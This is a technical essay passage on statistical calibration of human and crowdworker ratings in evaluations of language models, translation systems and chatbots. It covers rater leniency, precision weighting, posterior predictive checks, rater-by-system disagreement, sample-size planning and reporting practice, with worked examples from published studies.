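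The reason to model groups or whole distributions is that an average can conceal who is affected. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of comments that people had rated for hatefulness, toxicity or offensiveness. In one, the number of hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. But in the two collections they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, and the patterns varied considerably between datasets. Dividing raters by age or gender in advance may therefore miss the real groups. An analyst can instead estimate an axis from the ratings, as the Community Notes model does, or predict the spread of ratings for each item.

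Someone choosing between two systems still needs a summary. The analyst can estimate each group's average and weight the averages to reflect the intended audience. If the audience is split evenly between the two tastes, the joke's score is 60. Choosing the weights means deciding how much each group's opinions count. If the analyst publishes the weights and the group averages, readers can apply their own weights.

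### Sparse ratings, full marks and priors

With few ratings per worker, the estimated precisions mostly reflect the prior. In the 2018 model, the posterior standard deviation of a precision, divided by its mean, is 1/√(2 + n/2), where n is the worker's number of ratings. This ratio is 0.71 with no ratings, 0.47 after five, and 0.16 after 70. If a worker's ratio is close to 0.71, the analyst has learned almost nothing about that worker's precision, and a shared precision is the safer choice.

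Refitting the model with other priors shows how much the choice of prior matters. The table compares three gamma priors, all with a mean of 2, for a worker whose squared residuals average 2.

| Prior (shape, rate) | Estimated precision after 5 ratings | After 70 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 4, 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Where to centre a prior can also be a policy choice. Goyal and colleagues centre theirs on a slope of 1, so new raters start with full influence. Centring it on 0 would make new raters earn their influence, which protects better against manipulation but slows the system down.

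Scores that cluster at the end of the scale cause a different problem. In the interview study by Zhang and Esposito, the typical category of the scoring form received full marks in more than 90 percent of recordings, so nearly all the information came from a few categories. If a lenient worker has an expected slider score of 95 and errors with a standard deviation of 15, the 2018 model puts 37 percent of that worker's scores above 100, the slider's maximum. Counting each worker's scores at 0 and 100 reveals the problem. Capping the scores in the model accounts for the cluster, but only harder items or a finer scale can recover the lost distinctions.

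### Posterior predictive checks

A general way to find misfit is a posterior predictive check, in which you generate artificial ratings from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones.

1. Choose a statistic that matters for the analysis, such as the share of scores at exactly 100, and compute it for the real data.
2. Draw one set of qualities, offsets and precisions from the posterior.
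3. Use them to simulate a rating for every filled cell of the rating table, leaving the empty cells empty.
4. Compute the same statistic for the simulated table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times.
6. Calculate the share of simulated tables in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real one. A share near 0 or 1 means that the model does not reproduce this feature of the data.

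In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) applied such checks to thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had examined for early tooth decay. They looked at the number of positive votes per X-ray. The Dawid-Skene model failed, with a share below 0.001, while a model that also gave each X-ray its own difficulty passed with 0.218.

An invented example shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each of five dentists detects decay in 60 percent of 100 decayed teeth. Dawid-Skene treats all decayed teeth as equally hard to diagnose, so it predicts that all five dentists will detect the decay in about 8 teeth (100 × 0.6⁵) and all five will miss it in about 1. Now suppose that half the teeth have obvious decay, which each dentist detects 95 percent of the time, and half have faint decay, which each detects 25 percent of the time. The average detection rate is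 still 60 percent, but all five dentists now detect the decay in about 39 teeth and all five miss it in about 12. Tables simulated from the model would contain far too few unanimous votes.

The statistic determines what a check can find. A model with separate parameters for each rater reproduces each rater's total number of positive votes almost automatically, so this total is a weak test. For the 2018 model, useful statistics include the largest gap between a worker's batch means, the smallest spread of scores within a batch, and the difference between early and late residuals.

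Passing one check does not make a model correct, and sometimes no available model passes. None of the models that Han and colleagues tried on entailment judgements from Mechanical Turk reproduced the votes per item. These checks also cannot reveal an error that all workers share. If all workers rate longer outputs higher, the quality estimates include that preference, and the simulated ratings still match the real ones.

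### Held-out prediction and simulated truth

Predicting hidden ratings exposed overfitting in the comparison by Paun and colleagues. The same test supports including slopes in the Community Notes model. Goyal and colleagues hid 20 percent of the ratings in each of ten random splits. The slopes lowered the mean squared prediction error from 0.082 to 0.079 and improved it in every split. Han and colleagues use leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each rating from all the others, with a fast approximation that avoids refitting the model thousands of times.

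A model can predict ratings well and still estimate quality badly, because a partisan's ratings are easy to predict. Simulated data can test the quality estimates because the analyst knows the true quality. Goyal and colleagues kept the real record of who rated which note but replaced the ratings with simulated ones. With half of the raters ignoring quality, the mean squared error of the quality estimates was 0.324 when all raters had equal influence and 0.204 when the model used slopes.

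The analyst should first simulate data that satisfy all of the model's assumptions. If the program works, about 90 percent of its 90 percent intervals will contain the true values. This test would expose a missing offset, like the one omitted from the 2018 paper's printed formula. In models for yes-or-no labels, it can also expose a solution that swaps the two answers and treats most raters as adversaries. Han and colleagues prevent this swap by requiring every rater to do better than chance. The next step is to break an assumption on purpose, for example by adding a bonus for length, and see how far the estimates move.

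### A short checklist

- Randomise the order of items and their assignment to workers, and include hidden repeats.
- Include some items of known quality that vary in length and other features likely to mislead the crowd.
- Confirm that shared items connect all the workers.
- Test the program on simulated data with known answers.
- For each worker, look at the spread within batches, the gap between batch means and the share of scores at 0 and 100.
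- Plot residuals against time and against length.
- Run posterior predictive checks on the features that matter for the comparison.
- Compare separate precisions with a shared one on hidden ratings, and refit with other priors.
- Give every version of a language model its own offset, and have each new version score the same anchor items.
- On subjective questions, report results by group and state the weights behind any overall score.

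## When calibration changes which system wins

Apart from the shrinkage described earlier, calibration can change a ranking either because some systems had more lenient workers than others or because workers disagree about which system is better. Offsets correct for uneven leniency. Disagreement is harder to handle, and a model with only an offset and a precision for each worker can produce false certainty about the ranking.

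### Who rated which system

Suppose two systems both have a quality of 3 on a five-point scale. A lenient worker adds 1 to every score and a strict worker subtracts 1. If each worker rates five items from each system, the offsets cancel and both systems average 3. Now suppose the workers split the items unevenly.

| | Ratings of system A | Ratings of system B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient worker (always gives 4) | 8 | 2 |
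| Strict worker (always gives 2) | 2 | 8 |
| Raw mean | 3.6 | 2.4 |

System A wins by 1.2 points, although neither worker thinks it is better. Comparing the systems within each worker's scores gives a difference of zero, and a model with offsets makes essentially this comparison. The star model of Kulikov and Miller would leave a gap of 0.15, because its prior pulls the offsets towards zero, leaving a little of the leniency in the systems' scores. That gap has a posterior standard deviation of 0.52, so it is not evidence of a real difference.

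A system's raw mean is approximately its calibrated score plus the average offset of its workers, weighted by how many ratings each worker gave it. Here the average offset is (8 × 1 − 2 × 1)/10 = +0.6 for system A and −0.6 for system B, which accounts for the whole gap between their raw means. In a published comparison, subtracting each system's calibrated score from its raw mean gives its approximate average offset, which shows why calibration changed the order even if the paper does not report who rated what.

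With the correction, an uneven split gives a less precise comparison than an even one. If errors have a variance of 1, the difference between the two systems has a variance of 0.20 with an even split. With the 8-to-2 split, each worker rates one system only twice, so each worker's own comparison has a variance of 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and the average of the two comparisons has a variance of 0.31. The 20 ratings are then about as informative as 13 evenly split ones. With a 10-to-0 split, they would provide no information about the difference, because no worker would have rated both systems.

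Random assignment balances leniency across systems only on average. If each rating goes to a random system and raters' leniency offsets have a standard deviation of ω, the difference in average leniency between two systems with n ratings each has a standard deviation of about ω√(2/n). When ω is half a star, this is 0.10 stars with 50 ratings per system and 0.02 with 1,000. Small studies therefore have the most to gain from calibration, but they also have less data for estimating the offsets.

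### Three chatbots and 41 annotators

The dialogue study of Kulikov and Miller is small in this sense, with 41 annotators and about 200 conversations (the text gives 201, but the counts for each system add up to 203). The three chatbots differed only in their search strategy. Greedy search takes the most likely next word at every step. Beam search extends five candidate replies at once, and iterative beam search does this 15 times, avoiding candidates it has already explored.

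| System | Stars, raw | Stars, calibrated | Share of bad exchanges, raw | Share of bad exchanges, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 2.30 ± 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.54 ± 0.07 |
| Beam search | 2.67 ± 0.86 | 2.70 ± 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 ± 0.90 | 2.67 ± 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Human partner | 3.62 ± 0.71 | 3.37 ± 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.003 |

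The chatbot using iterative beam search does best on raw star ratings and on the raw share of bad exchanges, but after calibration the one using plain beam search is ahead on both.

The ± figures for the raw and calibrated scores measure different things, as Kulikov and Miller point out in a footnote, so the calibrated figures being about a quarter the size does not mean that calibration made the scores four times as precise. A raw figure is the standard deviation of individual ratings. It describes how much conversations and annotators vary, and would stay about the same with a thousand more conversations. A calibrated figure is the posterior standard deviation of the system's score, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. Dividing a raw figure by the square root of the number of conversations gives the standard error of the raw mean, which can be compared with the calibrated figure. Greedy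 search had 50 conversations, so its standard error is 0.98/√50 = 0.14, and those of the other systems are between 0.10 and 0.13. The calibrated scores are therefore about half as precise as the raw means, because they include uncertainty about the annotators' offsets, which the standard error leaves out, and because the model assumes more noise than the ratings contain.

Kulikov and Miller conclude that greedy search "significantly lags behind" both kinds of beam search on every measure, but they do not report a statistical test. The gap between beam and greedy search is 0.40, and the posterior standard deviations of the scores are near 0.25. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.36, and the probability that beam search is better is only 87 percent.

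That calculation is too pessimistic. If the annotators as a group are more lenient than the model estimates, all four scores are too high, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For 41 annotators with five randomly assigned conversations each, the model's assumptions imply a posterior standard deviation of about 0.21 both for each score, which is close to the published figures, and for the difference between two scores. The next table uses that value.

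| Comparison | Raw gap and its standard error | Calibrated gap | Approximate probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam over greedy | 0.11 ± 0.18 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Iterative beam over greedy | 0.24 ± 0.19 | 0.37 | 96% |
| Beam over iterative beam | −0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.03 | 56% |
| Human over beam | 0.95 ± 0.15 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

The evidence against greedy search is fairly strong, though slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. Most of it comes from the calibration, and the raw star ratings alone would not support the claim that greedy search is worse. The change of order between the two beam searches means very little, since neither the raw lead nor the calibrated one is distinguishable from zero. Kulikov and Miller also call the two indistinguishable.

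The calibrated scores also rest on few samples. The sampler drew 150 after 50 warm-up steps, whereas the sampling program Stan keeps 4,000 by default. Even if all 150 were independent, the average difference between the two beam searches would have a simulation error of about 0.02, nearly as large as the 0.03 lead. With a 97 percent probability that greedy search is worse, it would come out ahead in only four or five of the 150 draws, and another run might give one or ten.

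For the exchanges, the sampler took only 30 warm-up steps and 100 samples, and the published uncertainty of 0.01 in beam search's share of bad exchanges looks too small. Beam search had about 51 conversations of five or six exchanges each, or some 280 labels. Even if all annotators had identical standards and every label were independent, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about 0.03. The sampler had probably not explored the whole posterior, so the reversal from 0.35 and 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.32 is no basis for preferring either method.

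Subtracting each system's calibrated star rating from its raw one gives the average offset of its annotators: about +0.26 for greedy search, −0.03 for beam search, +0.13 for iterative beam search and +0.25 for the human partners. Greedy search's annotators seem to have been 0.29 stars more lenient than beam search's. If offsets accounted for half of the variance in the ratings, random assignment would typically produce a difference of about 0.12. Either the assignment was unlucky or the short sampling run exaggerated the correction. Kulikov and Miller show that annotators do differ: in their plot of each annotator's ratings of greedy search, three annotators have clearly separate averages. A table of how often each annotator rated each system would help settle the question.

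### A correction that created a winner

Standardising can also create a difference between systems. In the 2017 WMT example from Mathur and colleagues, the organisers had rated the 4-gigabyte and 8-gigabyte baselines separately, and standardising turned a slight lead for the 4-gigabyte baseline into a significant one.

If workers rate only one system, converting their ratings to z-scores gives that system a mean of exactly zero, however good or bad it is. A system rated alongside stronger competitors gets a mean below zero. Suppose the 8-gigabyte baseline averages 50 points in a pool that averages 54, the 4-gigabyte baseline is rated alone and averages 51, and scores have a standard deviation of 25. The raw gap of 1 point is 0.04 standard deviations. After standardising, the 8-gigabyte baseline is at (50 − 54)/25 = −0.16 and the 4-gigabyte baseline is at 0, so the gap is four times as large.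 With 2,000 ratings of each system, the gap grows from 1.3 standard errors to 5.

These numbers are invented, and the cause in 2017 may have been different. The raw scores do not show which baseline was better either, because separate groups of workers may differ in leniency. A Bayesian model could have solved the problem only if the two evaluations had shared workers or items.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within ordinary campaigns. WMT has sometimes standardised scores within each batch of 100 to 200 segments (usually single sentences) and sometimes across everything a worker rated. Knowles and Lo explain that batch-level standardising can give different z-scores to two segments that a worker scored the same, because one was in a better batch. They compared workers' raw scores with their batch-level z-scores in WMT's 2022 data. The rank correlation was above 0.9 for most workers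 but fell as low as 0.76. Standardising should not change how a worker's items rank, so any correlation below 1 is a sign of distortion.

Showing workers whole passages has also made the assignment of systems to workers less balanced. In 2018, workers saw isolated sentences in random order, and a batch included all systems in about equal numbers. Since then, workers have often rated about ten consecutive sentences from one system before moving to another passage, so a worker who rates 200 sentences sees only 20 blocks. With 12 systems assigned at random, the worker has a (11/12)^20, or 18 percent, chance of never seeing a particular system, and will miss about two of the 12 on average. Blocks also make chance differences in leniency larger. If workers' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and each system has 1,000 ratings, two systems' workers typically differ in average leniency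 by 0.4 points with single sentences and 1.4 points with blocks of ten.

Knowles and Lo propose a calibration set, a fixed group of segments that every worker rates. The analyst computes each worker's mean and standard deviation from this set alone and uses them to standardise the worker's other scores. Because everyone rates the same texts, differences between the workers' means come from the workers. In 2022 the set contained up to 100 segments. This was less than 3 percent of the work for English into Chinese, where the median worker rated another 3,600 segments, and 11 percent for English into Japanese, where the median was 800.

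A calibration set cannot make workers agree on which translations are good. Across the six language pairs, the median rank correlation between two workers' scores ranged from 0.14 for English into Chinese to 0.48 for English into Czech. Subtracting an offset or dividing by a standard deviation does not change these correlations. Some of the disagreement is random error, which averages out over many segments, but consistent disagreement about a system does not average out.

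Another remedy is to have each worker rate every system on the same passages, which removes offsets from the comparison. Knowles and Lo rejected it because workers would tire of reading the same sentence repeatedly. The contrastive evaluation WMT adopted in 2026 comes close to this design by showing several translations of a document together.

### Severity in recommender dialogues

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, examined a case where workers had few items in common. The items were 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. After the researchers removed careless participants, 117 workers remained. Each had rated about nine conversations on 18 questions, such as how accurate the recommendations were. Each conversation received four to eight ratings per question,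 for a total of 1,053 ratings per question.

Reliability here is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations. A model without worker effects estimated this share at 0.00 for 17 of the 18 questions, as if the ratings contained no information. When the model also included an offset for each worker, the reliability of a single rating was above zero for all 18 questions, ranging from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. For the average of about five ratings, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

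Müller and colleagues conclude that the signal becomes visible only when the model accounts for severity. The contrast is probably less dramatic than that. The two measures are

without worker effects: V_conversation / (V_conversation + V_residual)

with worker effects: V_conversation / (V_conversation + V_worker + V_residual)

where V is a variance. The simpler model has no term for workers, so their severity becomes part of its residual, and both formulas divide the same quantity by the same total. When workers receive conversations at random, as they did here, the two results should be nearly equal. Krippendorff's alpha, which also treats severity as disagreement, was 0.28 for accuracy, close to the 0.30 and far from zero. The zeros therefore look like a failure of the fitting program, and the results of the model with worker effects are more believable.

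Subtracting offsets can still be useful for such data, because it removes V_worker from the errors and makes conversations with different workers easier to compare. How much this helps depends on the size of V_worker, which Müller and colleagues do not report. The study also has no systems to rank, since people wrote both sides of every conversation.

### When workers disagree about the systems

A system-by-worker interaction is a disagreement between workers about which system is better, beyond differences in their general leniency and random error. For example, one worker may prefer long answers and another short ones when the systems' answers differ in length. Balanced assignment does not remove this disagreement, and weighting workers by their precision can let one worker's preference decide the ranking.

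Suppose three workers rate the same 100 translations from each of two systems, so their offsets cancel. The first worker has a precision of 4 and scores system A higher by 0.6 on average. The other two have a precision of 1 each and score system B higher by 0.4. The plain average puts B ahead by 0.07. Weighting by precision gives

(4 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.27

in favour of A. With its prior, the 2018 model would estimate a lead of 0.23 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, and so report that A is almost certainly better. Two of the three workers prefer B.

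The model is this confident because it treats the workers' preferences as random errors, which should average out over 100 translations per system. More translations would make it more confident still. But the only evidence of what other readers would prefer is the three workers' preferences of +0.6, −0.4 and −0.4. Their mean is −0.07 with a standard error of 0.33, which favours neither system.

Adding a term for the interaction corrects the overconfidence. If system s produced item i, the last line of the 2018 model becomes

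r_ij ~ N(μ_i + β_j + γ_sj, 1/τ_j)

where γ_sj is worker j's extra liking for system s. It has a normal prior with mean 0 and a variance that the analyst estimates from the data. To separate γ_sj from random error, workers have to rate several items from each of several systems. The three preferences above would then count as three observations, however many translations each worker had rated.

In *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), Mechanical Turk workers and the researchers' colleagues rated short stories by people, by GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) and by several programs built on much smaller language models. The colleagues generally gave higher scores, but this did not affect the comparison because each group rated every system. Both groups clearly preferred GPT-3 to the smaller programs. On the short everyday stories, however, the crowdworkers scored the human authors above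 GPT-3 on four of five qualities, whereas the colleagues scored GPT-3 higher on all five. The groups read different stories, with only 20 titles each, so the reversal may come from the stories, the raters or chance.

### Nineteen significant differences, or none

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured the interaction directly in *Two Emojis of Difference*, an audit of their own benchmark. Eight language models had summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis each. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but their leniency affects all systems equally because each of them rated every summary.

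The systems' average scores ranged from 3.33 for Grok-4-Fast to 3.67 for Gemma-3-27B. The usual test, which averages the three raters' scores for each summary and then compares two systems sentence by sentence, showed significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly.

The two analyses use different error terms. An analysis of variance expresses the spread between the systems' averages as a mean square, here 11.85, and divides it by the error term, which is the mean square of the variation that could have produced such a spread by chance.

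| What counts as chance | Its mean square | F, the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover noise in single ratings | 0.64 | 18.62 | below 10^−16 |
| Raters' disagreement about systems | 20.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

These three raters did prefer some systems to others on average, and for a claim about them alone, the right error term is the noise in single ratings. A claim about Bangla speakers in general has to allow for other speakers having different preferences, so the right error term is the interaction between rater and system. The ratio of 0.59 is below 1, so the systems' averages are closer together than the raters' disagreement alone would lead us to expect.

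The mean squares also show why more sentences would not help. They imply an interaction variance of (20.25 − 0.64)/290 = 0.068, so a rater's liking for a system typically departs from the average liking by 0.26 points. The variance of the difference between two systems' averages is then about

2 × ( 0.068 / raters + 0.64 / (raters × sentences) )

With three raters and 290 sentences, the standard error is 0.22, of which noise in single ratings accounts for only 0.04. Gemma-3-27B's lead over Grok-4-Fast is nearly nine standard errors by the usual calculation, which counts only that noise, but 1.6 when the full standard error is used. Adding sentences reduces only the noise in single ratings, so the standard error would still be 0.21 with a million sentences.

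Using more raters shrinks both terms, even if the number of ratings stays the same. Each system had 870 ratings. If 30 people had each rated all eight systems on 29 different sentences, the standard error would have been about 0.08.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking, in which real differences between systems make up at least 80 percent of the variance in the systems' averages, would take 27 raters at 290 sentences. This figure is probably too low, because the calculation appears to treat the whole observed spread between the averages as real, although an F below 1 means that the standard estimate of the real variance is zero. If the systems are equally good, no number of raters will produce a reliable ranking. But three raters cannot show that the systems are equal, because with a standard error of 0.22 they could easily miss a real difference of 0.3 points.

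Much of the disagreement was about length. For each additional emoji, one rater's score rose by 0.33 points, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's did not rise. The systems averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 emojis, so length alone could separate two systems by almost 0.8 points in one rater's scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

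Leaving out one rater at a time is an easy check that needs no statistical model. Gemma-3-27B won with all three raters, but Claude-3-Haiku won when the first rater was left out. Without the third, Mistral-Large won and Claude-3-Haiku came last. A model that corrected only for offsets would have left all of these rankings unchanged.

### How many workers a test needs

Crowdsourced campaigns usually have far more than three workers, but the same people still rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much this overlap affects significance tests, using simulations in which the right answer is known. Model A's outputs follow real people's ratings, and model B's are the same except that a fixed share is replaced at random. A good test should therefore find that model A matches people better.

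Pandita and colleagues built thousands of artificial datasets by resampling ratings from real ones. In one version, they drew ratings separately for each item, as if every item had its own workers. In the other, they drew workers and kept each worker's ratings together, so a strict worker stayed strict across items. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05, trying budgets of up to 50,000 ratings and up to 100 raters per item.

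| Data and measure | Share of B's outputs replaced | Ratings needed, new workers for every item | Ratings needed, workers kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Chatbot safety, average error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, average error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is how often a model matches the most common label, and average error is how far its labels are from people's. Ignoring that the same workers rate multiple items makes a dataset look two to five or more times as informative as it is. With 30 percent of B's outputs replaced and 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when every item had new workers and 0.045 when the simulation kept workers together.

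The best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 for average error on the safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. These figures do not apply to a ranking by average quality, because this study, like the earlier one by Homan and colleagues, tests how well models reproduce people's disagreements. For ranking systems, one rating per item from many different workers is still a good design. Both kinds of evaluation need enough different people and a test that accounts for who gave which rating.

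For a ranking, an analyst can estimate the required number from a pilot in which a few workers rate all systems on the same items. If the interaction has a standard deviation of g and the smallest difference worth detecting is d, the standard error should be no more than about d/2.8 for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Ignoring the noise in single ratings, this takes about

16 g² / d²

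workers who each rate both systems. With the emoji study's g of 0.26, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 12 workers and detecting 0.1 points takes about 108. A pilot with three workers gives only a rough value of g, so it is safer to plan for more.

### What to report

Readers cannot tell what calibration changed from the calibrated scores alone, so a paper should also report the raw means and label each ± as a standard deviation of ratings, a standard error or a posterior standard deviation. If the two sets of scores rank the systems differently, the average offset of each system's workers shows how much of the change comes from leniency. The rest comes from precision weights, shrinkage or other terms in the model. Refitting the model with a single shared precision shows how much the weights contributed.

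The assignment table has a row for each worker, a column for each system and the number of ratings in each cell. It contains no personal information if workers are identified by anonymous codes. For a campaign with hundreds of workers, researchers can release the table with the data and report in the paper how many workers rated each system, how many rated both systems in each important comparison, and the largest share of a system's ratings that came from one person. These counts would have shown immediately that no comparison between the two 2017 baselines was reliable.

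Rankings also need a probability for each important comparison, calculated as the share of posterior draws in which one system scores higher than the other. This has to be computed from the joint draws, because separate ± figures don't show how much of the uncertainty the systems share. In the dialogue study, the choice of method made the difference between 87 and 97 percent. The report should also state the number of draws and include a check that several chains agree.

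The probability's reliability depends on the model. If the claim is about readers in general, the model should include the system-by-worker interaction. When there are too few ratings per worker to estimate this interaction, the analyst can resample workers, keeping each worker's ratings together, and count how often the systems' order changes. With fewer than about ten workers, reporting each worker's average for every system is more informative. Sadab and Sakhawat also recommend reporting each rater's mean and standard deviation, and comparing outputs of equal length alongside the overall scores.

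For the two beam searches, the report would give raw scores of 2.67 and 2.80, calibrated scores of 2.70 and 2.67, and a probability of about 56 percent that plain beam search is better. The two methods would tie in the ranking.
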